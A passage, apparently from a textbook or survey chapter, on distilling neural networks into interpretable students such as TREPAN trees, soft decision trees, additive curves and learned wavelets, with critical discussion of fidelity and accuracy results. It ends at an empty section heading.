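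The two kinds of tree differ only in their targets, because Gini impurity, the standard splitting rule for classification trees, is equivalent to minimising the squared error on labels written as zeros and ones. On MNIST, the teacher was right on 99.25% of test digits, so its hard labels would have been nearly identical to the true ones, and the gain must come mainly from the extra information in the logits. But a tree that tests one pixel at a time models handwriting poorly with either kind of target. The gain is small beside the remaining gap of almost 13 points between student and teacher, and even with unlimited depth the distilled tree reached only 88.3%.

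### Why the choice of inputs matters

A student matches its teacher only on inputs like those used to fit it. Suppose the teacher computes x² and the student has to be a straight line. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line is x − 1/6, which is never off by more than 1/6. For inputs between 1 and 2, the best line is 3x − 13/6, which is equally accurate there. But at x = 2, the first line gives 1.83, while the teacher gives 4. The slopes also differ by a factor of three, so two people who each looked at one of the lines would reach different conclusions about how strongly the teacher depends on x.

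The student is usually trained on the teacher's outputs for the original training inputs, but unlabelled or synthetic inputs also work because the teacher provides the labels. The extra data is most useful for trees, because each split divides the remaining examples and the lower nodes soon have very few. However, many synthetic inputs may be unrealistic, and a small tree then uses up its few splits on cases that never occur.

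### A tree grown by querying the network

Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, used synthetic inputs to keep the lower nodes supplied. Their algorithm, TREPAN, treats the network as an oracle that will classify any input:

1. Label all the training examples with the network's predictions and put them in a single node.
2. Choose the node with the largest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network.
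3. If fewer than 1,000 examples are available at that node, generate more. Draw each feature at random from its distribution in the training data, subject to the tests on the path from the root, and let the network label the result.
4. Find the best test of a single feature, then try to improve it by adding conditions. The final test may have the form "at least two of these three conditions hold".
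5. Split the node. Query the network again at each new node, and make the node a leaf if almost all inputs there belong to one class.
6. Return to step 2 until no nodes are left to split or the tree has 15 internal nodes.

The rule in step 2 puts the splits where they raise fidelity most. A node that receives 30% of inputs and has 80% fidelity scores 0.06, so it is split before a node that receives 5% of inputs and has 50% fidelity, which scores 0.025.

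Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard algorithm that fits trees to the true labels. The tasks were diagnosing heart disease, recognising two kinds of DNA sequence, and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Internal nodes, C4.5 | Internal nodes, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
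| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, significantly so on all but the promoter task. Another algorithm that used the same kind of elaborate test, but learned from the true labels, was also less accurate than TREPAN, so the tests don't explain the difference. TREPAN's trees also had fewer nodes than C4.5's, but each node takes longer to read. Measured by the total number of conditions in their tests, TREPAN's trees were much smaller only for protein-coding DNA (36 compared with 155), and were about twice as large for the promoters.

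Average fidelity can also hide where a tree and its network disagree. In the promoter result, the two accuracies and the fidelity imply that the tree was right on about 60% of the cases the network got wrong. That is good for classification, but it makes the tree nearly useless for finding out why the network made those mistakes.

Drawing each feature separately is a weakness of the method, because the synthetic inputs lose most of the correlations in the real data. For example, TREPAN may query the network with an input that describes a pregnant man, unless a test on the path rules it out.

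### The soft decision tree

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, changed the tree so that gradient descent could train it. Each inner node i has a filter w_i, with one weight for every feature, and sends the input x to the right with probability

p_i(x) = σ(β(x · w_i + b_i))

where σ is the logistic function, b_i is a bias, and a larger β makes the decision sharper. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives P_ℓ(x), the probability of reaching leaf ℓ. Each leaf holds a fixed distribution Q_ℓ over the classes, which is the same for every input that arrives there.

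Training adjusts all the filters and leaves together to minimise the average cross-entropy between the leaves and the target T, weighted by the path probabilities:

− Σ_ℓ P_ℓ(x) Σ_k T_k log Q_ℓk

This formula follows Frosst and Hinton's description in words, because their printed formula takes the logarithm of a negative number. The target T combines the true label with the teacher's probabilities.

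Trees trained this way tended to get stuck with nodes that sent nearly every input to the same side. Frosst and Hinton therefore added a penalty for each node,

− λ · (0.5 · log α + 0.5 · log(1 − α))

where α is the average share of inputs that go right. Without the factor λ, it is 0.69 for an even split and 2.31 when 99% of inputs go the same way. They halved λ at each level, because a node near the bottom may have good reason to split its inputs unevenly.

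The tree's prediction was the distribution in the leaf at the end of the most probable path. Averaging over all the leaves was marginally more accurate, but the explanation would then have involved every filter in the tree.

| Dataset | Depth | Soft tree trained on labels | Distilled soft tree | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect-4 | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |
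| Letter | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

Distillation closed about half of the accuracy gap between the soft tree and its teacher on MNIST, but only a sixth on Letter, a dataset of numerical measurements of printed capital letters. Frosst and Hinton didn't report fidelity, but the accuracies they reported put limits on it. On MNIST, the tree must have agreed with its teacher on 96% to 97.6% of test digits. On Letter, agreement must have been between 77% and 85%, so that tree is a poor guide to what its teacher does.

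The MNIST tree's transparency is also debatable. It has 255 filters with 784 weights each, or about 200,000 numbers. Explaining one prediction requires only the eight filters on its path, which can be viewed as images, and some of them make sense. In a smaller tree, for example, a node separates 3s from 8s by checking for ink in the two places where a 3 is open and an 8 is closed. In the Connect-4 tree, the first filter separates games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre. But Frosst and Hinton chose which filters to interpret, and they did not test whether other people could follow the tree or predict its decisions.

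### One curve per feature

An additive model is easier to read in full. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, approximated a network F by a constant plus one curve for each feature:

g(x) = h_0 + h_1(x_1) + … + h_d(x_d)

They ran the teacher on the training inputs, recorded its logits (or its predictions, when the task was to predict a number), and chose the curves that minimised the average of (F(x) − g(x))². They built the curves either from small trees, fitted to one feature after another in repeated rounds, or from splines, which are smooth curves made of joined polynomials. Both gave similar results.

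Each curve shows a feature's contribution over the feature's whole range, which an attribution does not. For example, a doctor could see the breathing rate at which the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia starts to rise.

A sum of curves cannot represent an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. If the teacher computes x_1 · x_2 and both features are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average output is zero at every value of x_1 and at every value of x_2. The best curves are therefore both flat, and someone reading them would conclude that neither feature matters. When Tan and colleagues added this product and two other interactions to an artificial function, the typical difference between teacher and student rose from 0.08 to 0.35. The product alone accounts for about 0.33. In other cases, a curve absorbs the average effect of an interaction, which changes the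 curve's shape.

The table shows the results for the students built from trees. Error is the root mean squared error, for which lower is better.

| Dataset | Curves | Measure | Teacher | Student | Difference between student and teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 12 | Error | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Loan risk scores | 22 | Error | 1.91 | 2.35 | 1.74 |
| Magic (telescope signals) | 10 | AUC | 0.941 | 0.908 | 1.78 |
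| Pneumonia | 46 | AUC | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.35 |
| FICO credit risk | 24 | AUC | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.15 |

The last column is in the units of the teacher's output, so its values aren't comparable between datasets. For pneumonia and credit risk, the student predicted as well as the teacher. For bicycle rentals, its error was more than twice the teacher's, probably because the effect of the hour depends on whether people are commuting that day. Tan and colleagues can add terms for pairs of features, but each is a surface, which is harder to read than a curve.

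The comparison leaves out an additive model fitted directly to the labels, so these figures don't show that distillation was useful for prediction. Such a model might have done just as well on the pneumonia and credit data. There is better evidence that the curves describe the teacher. In one experiment, the teacher received blood oxygen and breathing rate only as a few broad categories, while the student received the exact values. The student's curves still showed steps at the boundaries of the categories.

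The curves also showed that the credit network's output rose as the time since a customer's most recent account grew longer, whereas lenders expected it to fall. When Tan and colleagues changed this feature directly in the data and reran the network, its output rose for 70% of the customers, which confirmed the curve's pattern.

### Exact conversion

All these students are approximations, so a rule found in one may not hold for the teacher. Some models, however, can be converted exactly. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) turns a majority-vote ensemble of decision trees into a single tree that gives the same answer for every input. The ensemble's thresholds divide the input space into boxes, and its answer is constant within each box. The algorithm finds the smallest equivalent tree for small groups of boxes, then combines these results to do the same for larger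 groups.

Even the smallest exact tree can be enormous. Suppose each tree in an ensemble has one yes-or-no split, on a different feature. With three trees, the smallest equivalent tree has 6 leaves, as many as the ensemble. With 21, the ensemble has 42 leaves and the smallest equivalent tree has 705,432, because its branches have to record the vote count along every path.

Real ensembles are less extreme. Vidal and colleagues converted forests of ten trees, averaging 51 leaves per forest, into single exact trees for six datasets with at most 17 features. The exact trees averaged 567 leaves when they minimized depth and 227 when they minimized the number of leaves. On a dataset of pulsar signals, the exact tree was smaller than the forest, but on a breast cancer dataset it had at least 14 times as many leaves.

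Many of these leaves cover combinations that no training example has. When the researchers removed every split with training examples on only one side, the average tree shrank from 567 leaves to 33, and accuracy fell only from 80.4% to 80.3%. The pruned trees are readable, but they are no longer guaranteed to match the original model on inputs unlike the training data. As a compromise, Vidal and Ferry suggest requiring exact agreement only on plausible inputs.

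A neural network built from ReLUs can also be converted exactly into a decision tree, because it is linear wherever the same units are active. For example, the network f(x) = ReLU(5x − 2) − ReLU(5x − 3) is equivalent to a tree with two tests and three leaves, which outputs 0 up to x = 0.4, 5x − 2 from there to x = 0.6, and 1 beyond that. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) automate this conversion for several types of network in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*. With many features, however, each test compares a weighted sum of them with a threshold, and n units can be active in up to 2ⁿ combinations, though many never occur. Monke and colleagues accept that the trees may be too complex to understand, and use them to calculate feature importance. They also report that image tasks can still be too large for the method.

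Theory suggests that better algorithms will solve only part of the problem. Boix-Adsera (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, notes that finding a decision tree from queries alone is computationally hard, which is why methods such as TREPAN rely on greedy search. He gives an efficient algorithm that also uses the network's internal activations, assuming they encode the tests along the tree's paths linearly. But a network can be distilled into a small tree only if such a tree exists. *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) proves that repeating a simple tree-like step a fixed number of times can produce a function that is quick to compute but has no decision tree of manageable size.

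### Recent students

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) distils a network trained by reinforcement learning to choose which connections to switch in a power grid. The resulting decision tree has 100 leaves and a depth of 18, and its first split depends on how one particular element of the grid is connected. The tree chose the network's top action in 78.3% of test states, and agreement rose to 99.9% when the researchers counted the top three choices. So the tree captures the few actions the network ranks highest, but an operator who used it to predict the network's next action would be wrong more than one time in five.

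A random forest with nearly a thousand times as many nodes did worse, at 63.3%. Dmitruka and Freivalds suspect the cause was their labels, which were three actions drawn at random from the network's probabilities in each state. The forest may have blended the inconsistent labels, while the small tree picked out the most common action. Fitting the students to the probabilities themselves would have avoided this noise.

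Other students are too large for a person to read, but a program can still check them for violations of a rule. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fits a separate tree to each agent in a group, using 100,000 recorded decisions. The trees have about 1,800 internal nodes at a depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20. A proof that a tree follows a rule applies to the network only where the two agree.

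The features a student receives also affect how small it can be. *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification* (2026) uses machine learning to classify a polynomial's roots as real or complex, a problem with a known answer. For cubic polynomials, a neural network given the raw coefficients reached 98.5% accuracy. A decision tree given the right ratio of two quantities computed from the coefficients reached 100% with a threshold of 3.999, compared with the theoretical value of 4. Symbolic regression, which searches for a formula automatically, found simple rules but failed for polynomials beyond the second degree.

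## Distilling a network with the help of its attributions

A decision tree could classify cubic polynomials with one threshold because it received the right ratio as an input. In most problems nobody knows the right features in advance, but a trained network may have learned something close to them. *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations* (Ha, Singh and colleagues, 2021) uses the network's attributions to look for such features. The method adjusts a set of features until the network's output depends mainly on a few of them, then fits a simple model to predict the true labels, rather than the network's outputs, from these features.

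### What a wavelet transform does

A wavelet transform rewrites a signal as coefficients for a wave-shaped template at different positions and scales. It uses two short lists of numbers, called filters. The low-pass filter h averages neighbouring values, and the high-pass filter g takes differences between them. Starting with the signal itself as a_0, each step computes

a_(j+1)[p] = Σ_n h[n − 2p] · a_j[n]

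d_(j+1)[p] = Σ_n g[n − 2p] · a_j[n]

The averages a_(j+1) are half as long as a_j, and the coefficients d_(j+1) hold the detail that the averaging removed. The next step applies the same filters to the averages, so it picks up patterns twice as long.

The simplest wavelet, named after Alfréd Haar, has h = (1/√2, 1/√2) and g = (1/√2, −1/√2). For the signal (5, 5, 1, 1), the first step gives averages of 7.07 and 1.41 and details of 0 and 0. The second step combines the two averages into an average of 6 and a detail of 4. The full transform is therefore (6, 4, 0, 0), and reversing the steps recovers the signal exactly. Two non-zero numbers are enough because the signal is a single drop from high to low, which is the shape of the Haar template.

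Different templates suit different signals. A common hand-designed wavelet, Daubechies 5 (DB5), has ten numbers in each filter. In a valid wavelet of this kind, the low-pass filter h gives the high-pass filter g by g[n] = (−1)ⁿ h[N − 1 − n], where N is the filter's length. The ten numbers in the low-pass filter therefore determine a wavelet of this length, and adaptive wavelet distillation learns these numbers.

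### Attributions for wavelet coefficients

The teacher takes the raw signal as its input, so ordinary attributions score points in time, not wavelet coefficients. Singh, Ha and colleagues (2020), in *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology*, solve this by placing the inverse transform in front of the network. They call the method TRIM. If Ψ is the transform and w = Ψx are the coefficients of the signal x, the rewritten network is

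f′(w) = f(Ψ⁻¹w + r), with r = x − Ψ⁻¹Ψx

The modified network gives the same output as the original but takes transform coefficients as its input, so any attribution method can score them. The residual r is the part of the original input that the inverse transform does not reconstruct. Without r, the original network would receive a slightly different signal, perhaps one unlike its training data.

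Suppose the teacher computes f(x) = (x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)/2. Its input gradients are ½, ½, −½ and −½, so all four points look equally important. In Haar coefficients the same function is f′(w) = w₂, with gradients of 0, 1, 0 and 0. Both attributions are correct, but the second is much simpler.

TRIM can also use transforms other than wavelets, and Singh and colleagues used it to score frequencies. In 500 simulated datasets, they made the label depend on a single frequency, trained a network on each dataset and checked whether that frequency got the highest score. Contextual decomposition failed in 0.4% of cases and integrated gradients in 4.2%. They did not test the plain gradient, which Ha and colleagues later used for distillation.

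### The three losses

Given m training signals x_i and a trained teacher, the method minimises

(1/m) Σ_i ‖x_i − x̂_i‖² + (1/m) Σ_i W(h, x_i) + γ Σ_i ‖TRIM(Ψx_i)‖₁

Only the filters change during this step. The first term, the reconstruction loss, keeps the transform from discarding information, where x̂_i is the signal rebuilt from its coefficients. The last term, the attribution loss, sums the absolute attributions of all the coefficients.

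The middle term, W, is the wavelet loss. It contains λ times the summed absolute size of the coefficients, which favours sparse representations of the signal. The rest of W penalises departures from the conditions for a valid wavelet:

- The low-pass filter must add up to √2 and its squares to 1, and the high-pass filter must add up to 0.
- The low-pass filter must be orthogonal to copies of itself shifted by 2, 4 or any other even number of places, so that Σ_n h[n] · h[n − 2k] = 0 for k ≠ 0.
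- At every frequency ω, the low-pass filter's response ĥ must satisfy |ĥ(ω)|² + |ĥ(ω + π)|² = 2.

These conditions also stop the method from lowering the attribution loss just by rescaling the coefficients. Doubling every coefficient, for example, would halve every gradient without finding better features. In a valid (orthogonal) transform, the squared gradients always have the same total. In the example above, they add up to 4 × ¼ = 1 for the raw signal and 1² = 1 for the Haar coefficients, but the absolute gradients add up to 2 for the raw signal and 1 for the coefficients. So with a valid wavelet, the attribution loss can fall only if the attribution becomes concentrated on fewer coefficients. Ha and colleagues warn that a large γ can push the filters away from these conditions.

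The researchers first tested whether the method could recover a known wavelet, DB5. They generated random signals of 64 numbers and made the outcome depend on three DB5 coefficients, plus a little noise. A network trained on 50,000 of these signals explained more than 99% of the variance in the outcome. They then started the distillation from a noisy copy of DB5 and from two other standard wavelets. All three runs ended much closer to DB5, and two of the learned wavelets were almost identical to it.

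However, they chose λ and γ by measuring the distance to DB5, which nobody could do in a real problem. The choice also mattered, since one starting wavelet needed a large γ and another a small one. The test therefore shows that the losses can lead to the right features, but it doesn't show that a user would find the right settings.

### Predicting whether a cell takes something in

The first real task came from cell biology. When a cell takes in material from outside, it often wraps a patch of its membrane in a coat of the protein clathrin. If the patch breaks off, another protein, auxilin, arrives to help take the coat apart. Ha and colleagues used recordings in which both proteins were fluorescent. The models had to predict the average brightness of the auxilin from a trace of 40 clathrin measurements.

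The teacher was an LSTM trained on 2,936 traces. Ha and colleagues distilled a wavelet from it, kept the six largest coefficients at each of five scales, and fitted a linear model to predict the measured auxilin from these 30 numbers. They chose λ and γ by cross-validation on the training traces. The table gives results on 1,005 test traces. R² is the share of the variance in auxilin that a model explains, and active coefficients are those whose size and attribution both exceed 0.001.

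| Model | R² | Active coefficients | Computation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model on DB5 wavelet | 0.197 | 70.4% | 0.0002 s |
| Linear model on learned wavelet, no attribution loss | 0.231 | 65.1% | 0.0002 s |
| LSTM teacher | 0.237 | – | 0.0449 s |
| Linear model on learned wavelet, all three losses | 0.262 | 57.4% | 0.0002 s |

The student explained 2.5 percentage points more of the variance than its teacher, a relative gain of about 10%, and was more than 200 times as fast. According to *Distilling neural networks into wavelet models using interpretations* (Ha, Singh and Yu, 2021), the result is striking because the researchers had spent years building the LSTM. But none of the models predicts auxilin well, since even the best leaves almost three quarters of the variance unexplained.

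The row without the attribution loss is the most important control. Learning the wavelet from the signals alone raised R² by 0.034 over the standard DB5 wavelet, and adding the teacher's attributions raised it by another 0.031. So the attributions account for nearly half of the total improvement, and without them the student would not have outperformed its teacher.

The student's advantage over the teacher is less certain than it looks. R² varied by only 0.001 across five training runs, but all five were tested on the same 1,005 traces, so this figure leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of traces. By the usual formula, an R² of 0.262 on that many traces has a standard error of about 0.024, roughly the size of the student's lead. Ha and colleagues did not report a paired comparison of the two models' errors, which would be more precise.

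The control also does not show whether the teacher was necessary. Of the three losses, only the attribution loss contains information about auxilin. Without it, the measured auxilin affects the wavelet only through the choice of λ. Ha and colleagues did not include a comparison in which the ten filter values are adjusted directly, together with the linear model, to predict the auxilin in the training traces. If that also reached 0.262, the gain would come from using the labels to shape the wavelet, and no network would be needed.

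The student is transparent. The learned wavelet responds to a large build-up of clathrin followed by a sharp drop, which matches how cells assemble the clathrin coat and then quickly take it apart. In one example, two coefficients accounted for most of a prediction of success, and a biologist could plot both over the original trace.

### Measuring matter in simulated universes

The second task was to estimate the density of matter in the universe (Ω_m). Gravity from matter bends the light of distant galaxies, and astronomers use the distortion to map where the mass is. For the teacher, Ha and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on maps from ten simulated universes, with Ω_m between 0.20 and 0.42.

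The student used a method that cosmologists had already developed, which examines the peaks in a map:

1. Apply small filters at every peak to measure how steep it is.
2. Make a histogram of the results.
3. Compare the histogram with the average histogram for each simulated universe, and predict the Ω_m of the closest match.

The filters came from the learned wavelet and were cut down to 3 × 3 pixels. The alternatives were the DB5 wavelet and two hand-designed filters from earlier cosmology research, the Laplace filter and the Roberts cross. The table gives the root mean square error, with its standard deviation over resampled test sets.

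| Model | Error in Ω_m (× 10⁻²) |
|---|---|
| Peaks with DB5 wavelet | 1.569 ± 0.048 |
| Peaks with Laplace filter | 1.369 ± 0.047 |
| Peaks with learned wavelet, no attribution loss | 1.354 ± 0.047 |
| Peaks with Roberts cross | 1.259 ± 0.039 |
| ResNet-18 teacher | 1.156 ± 0.024 |
| Peaks with learned wavelet, all three losses | 1.029 ± 0.033 |

The attribution loss lowered the error by 24%, far more than chance variation between test maps would explain. This result supports the attributions more strongly than the cell-biology result does.

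The student's lead over the ResNet is harder to interpret. The student always predicts the Ω_m of one of the ten simulated universes. If the test maps come from the same ten, as the description of the data suggests, its error is exactly zero whenever it picks the right universe. The ResNet can predict any number, so it doesn't have this advantage. The comparison would be fairer if the ResNet's predictions were rounded to the nearest of the ten values. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between filters, because every filter was used in the same procedure.

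The improvement also may not have come from sparser attributions. The share of active coefficients was 62.0% with DB5, 61.6% with the wavelet learned without attributions and 61.0% with all three losses. A cutoff of 0.001 is a crude measure of sparsity, but the error changed much more than this share did. The attribution loss may have helped mainly by giving the filters a better shape for measuring peaks. The learned filters are symmetric and resemble filters that cosmologists had already used to find peaks.

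Ha and colleagues count ten learned parameters in this student, the values of the low-pass filter. They leave out the average histograms and their covariances, which the student also needs and which come from the training maps. A cosmologist can still follow every step, which matters more here than the number of parameters.

### How a student can beat its teacher

The wavelet students learned their predictions from the true labels, so their training did not favour reproducing the teacher's mistakes. A linear model with 30 inputs is also less able than an LSTM to fit the noise in 2,936 traces.

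The researchers' own knowledge also helped. They kept the largest coefficients wherever they occurred, which built in the assumption that an event's timing within the trace doesn't matter. The LSTM had to learn this from the data. But the design alone doesn't explain the result, because the DB5 student had the same design and did worse than the LSTM.

The student is less useful for auditing the LSTM. Ha and colleagues describe the pattern of build-up and drop as knowledge extracted from the LSTM. The wavelet's shape does depend on the LSTM's gradients, but the linear weights came from the labels. They also reported accuracy but not fidelity, so we can't tell from these results how often the student and the LSTM agree.

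There is little evidence yet on how widely the method works. Ha and colleagues tested it on two scientific problems whose signals suit wavelets, and they expect no benefit for text or DNA sequences. They used only the plain gradient, which can miss features that the teacher relies on, and even this requires second derivatives during distillation. Starting from a random filter made the student's accuracy unstable, so it is better to start from a known wavelet. The user must also choose λ, γ and the number of scales.

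### Students that match the teacher's attributions

A smaller student network can also be trained to copy its teacher's attributions, so that it produces similar heat maps as well as the same outputs. The students in the experiments below are convolutional networks with fewer parameters than their teachers. They need less computation but are no easier to interpret.

A linear teacher shows why attributions might help. If it has 100 features, each output gives the student one equation for 100 unknown weights, so the student needs outputs for 100 different inputs to find them. A single gradient contains all 100 weights. A real network's gradient varies from one input to the next, but it still shows how the output changes near each training example, which the output alone does not.

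Park, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, found that shrinking a network distorts its heat maps even on images it still classifies correctly. Their teacher was a VGG16 network with 15.2 million parameters, trained to recognise objects in the PASCAL VOC photographs. On correctly classified images, the highest point of the teacher's Grad-CAM map fell on the object 80% of the time, compared with 67% for a distilled student with 290,000 parameters.

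To prevent this, they added a penalty to the student's training loss:

β ‖ M_s/‖M_s‖ − M_t/‖M_t‖ ‖

Here M_s and M_t are the heat maps of the student and the teacher. Dividing each map by its overall size means that only the pattern has to match. Park and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The first sums the squared activations in the last convolutional layer. It shows where the network is active but uses no gradients and doesn't depend on the class. The second is Grad-CAM, and the third is Grad-CAM with randomly chosen feature maps left out. The table gives results for the smallest student. Mean average precision measures how well a network ranks the images that contain each object above those that don't.

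| Training | Mean average precision | Highest point on the object | Similarity to teacher's maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 76.9% | 67.3% | 0.56 |
| Outputs and activation maps | 79.6% | 78.5% | 0.65 |
| Outputs and Grad-CAM | 80.1% | 79.6% | 0.81 |
| Outputs and randomised Grad-CAM | 80.9% | 79.1% | 0.84 |
| Teacher | 91.8% | 80.2% | – |

Matching the maps improved the student's predictions as well as its heat maps. But activation maps alone, which aren't attributions in the sense used here, provided about two thirds of the gain in precision. They provided nearly all of it for a student with half as many channels as the teacher in every layer, where precision was 83.8% with outputs only, 86.5% with activation maps and 86.6% with Grad-CAM. For a student with a quarter of the channels, they provided only about a third. Class-specific attributions therefore seem to add something for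 the smaller students, but much of the benefit comes from training the student to match where the teacher is active.

Park and colleagues also checked the smallest student with three attribution methods not used in training. With layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through the network layer by layer, the highest point fell on the object 53% of the time after ordinary distillation and 64% after matching, compared with 65% for the teacher. The student's results also improved with the other two methods. The penalty therefore changed more than the one map it acted on, unlike the top-layer attention penalty in text classification. Confirming that it also changed what the student relied on would require tests on altered images.

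### When matching helps most

The benefit of attributions depends on how much data the student gets. Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, minimise

L_KD + λ · (1 − cos(E_T, E_S))

where L_KD is the usual loss for copying softened outputs. E_T and E_S are the teacher's and student's heat maps for the class that the teacher predicts, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. They distilled a ResNet-34 with 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet into a ResNet-18, using Grad-CAM maps. Agreement is the student's fidelity to the teacher's predicted classes.

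| Training images per class | Accuracy, outputs only | Accuracy, outputs and maps | Agreement, outputs only | Agreement, outputs and maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 61.7% |
| 200 | 63.1% | 64.1% | 71.9% | 73.2% |
| All | 71.8% | 71.8% | 81.2% | 81.6% |

With 50 images per class, about 4% of the data, the maps raised accuracy by 5 points and agreement by 6. With all the data, over a million images, they made no difference to accuracy and hardly any to agreement. The linear example would suggest this pattern, since attributions give the student more information per image, which matters less when it has more images. Even with all the data, the student disagreed with its teacher on 18% of test images.

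Matching maps without the teacher's outputs also worked far less well than ordinary distillation. With 50 images per class, an earlier method called CAT-KD, which matches class activation maps but takes its labels from the data instead of the teacher, reached 32.2% accuracy, compared with 23.3% from training on labels alone. However, CAT-KD shrinks its maps to 2 × 2, which may discard much of the information in them.

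Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also tested whether a student can inherit a teacher's resistance to a spurious feature. They used Waterbirds-100 and a teacher trained with human annotations to focus on the bird instead of the background. They report that a student trained to match the teacher's heat maps was more accurate on birds shown against the wrong background than a student trained by ordinary distillation. Only the teacher needs annotations, so they don't have to be provided again for each student. If the teacher relied on the background, however, matching its heat maps would presumably teach the student to do the same.

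Computing the teacher's maps for every cropped or flipped version of an image takes time. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that they could compute each map once, then crop and flip it along with the image. The result only approximates the teacher's map for the altered image, but without this shortcut, anyone with a large teacher would lose most of the time saving.

### Using a student to test explanations

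The same set-up can measure how informative an explanation is. In 2020 Danish Pruthi and colleagues proposed training a student to predict a teacher's outputs, with and without the teacher's explanations, and measuring the explanations' value by how much they improve the student's fidelity. The student receives explanations only during training, because at test time they could reveal the answer, for instance by highlighting the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one. They compared attribution methods on text classification and question answering, and the differences between methods were fairly consistent across different kinds of student.

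This test doesn't rely on people to judge which heat map looks right. But it measures how useful an explanation is to a particular student, which isn't the same as faithfulness. The ImageNet results suggest that even a perfectly faithful attribution might not help a student that already has enough data.

The form of the explanation can also matter. In *Improving Knowledge Distillation with Teacher's Explanation*, Chowdhury, Liang and colleagues (2023) have the teacher score groups of features instead of single ones, and report that the resulting students substantially outperform ordinary distilled students of similar complexity. They describe these students as low-complexity, but a person may still not be able to understand how they work.

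A transparent student might gain less from matching attributions, because its main limitation is often a lack of flexibility, which more information about the teacher doesn't fix. For example, a model made of one curve per feature can't represent the product x₁ · x₂. A shortage of data is also less of a problem, since the teacher can label new inputs. Attributions are more likely to help in choosing the student's features, as they did for the wavelets, because better features can make a simple model flexible enough.

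## What a distilled model keeps and what it loses

People who distil a network usually report the student's average fidelity, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the network. This average can hide poor fidelity on rare inputs. Suppose the student agrees with the network on 945 of 950 common inputs but only 10 of 50 rare ones. Its fidelity is 95.5% overall but 20% on the rare inputs. If those are patients with an unusual disease, a doctor who used the student to predict the network's diagnoses would be wrong about four in five of them.

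The average also depends on the mix of inputs. If rare and common inputs became equally frequent, the same student's fidelity would fall to 59.7% without any change to either model. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that the largest group dominates the fit when a single model has to fit several groups. If the groups are similar in size, the model may fit an average that describes none of them.

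High average fidelity may also be trivial to achieve. If a network classifies 95% of skin lesions as benign, a student that always answers "benign" has 95% fidelity.

### Students that could match their teacher but don't

A short tree can't reproduce a large network, so some loss is unavoidable. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) removed this limit by giving the student the same architecture as the teacher. The student could then, in principle, have matched the teacher perfectly by ending up with the same weights.

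In an easy case, the student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images. The teacher was a small network that had learned from 200 handwritten digits, and distillation used up to several hundred thousand images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a ResNet-56 student agreed with its ResNet-56 teacher on less than 80%, even with 50,000 synthetic images added. With an ensemble of five networks as the teacher, the best of many training recipes reached 86% agreement.

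More data and larger students helped little. Students differed from their teachers mainly because training failed to find weights that matched the teacher's behaviour. In a test with a smaller network, ResNet-20, the student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of the images used for distillation after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then set the student's starting weights part of the way from random values to the teacher's weights. Starting a quarter of the way made little difference, but starting three eighths of the way gave nearly 100% agreement.

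This failure doesn't affect every transparent student. A computer can find the best linear model for squared error exactly, so a linear student loses fidelity only because it is too inflexible or its training inputs were unrepresentative. A soft decision tree trained by gradient descent may have both problems.

Some of the agreement between a student and its teacher also has nothing to do with distillation. Two unrelated models that are right on 75% and 95% of cases must both be right, and so agree, on at least 70%. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained other students in the same way from a different teacher and measured how well they agreed with the first teacher. These students often agreed with it nearly as well as its own student did, so much of a student's fidelity may come from both models being right.

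A student's accuracy doesn't indicate its fidelity, meaning how closely its predictions match the teacher's. When teacher and student had the same architecture, adding synthetic images raised fidelity but lowered accuracy, because the student had been more accurate than the teacher it was now copying more closely. When the teacher was an ensemble, both fidelity and accuracy rose. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher.

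Distillation seems to pass on the teacher's mistakes disproportionately, and more so as training relies more on the teacher's outputs, according to *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025). The gains in accuracy were often no larger than those from random controls. This is bad for someone who wants a better classifier, but it could help an auditor find the teacher's mistakes.

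### Behaviour on new kinds of input

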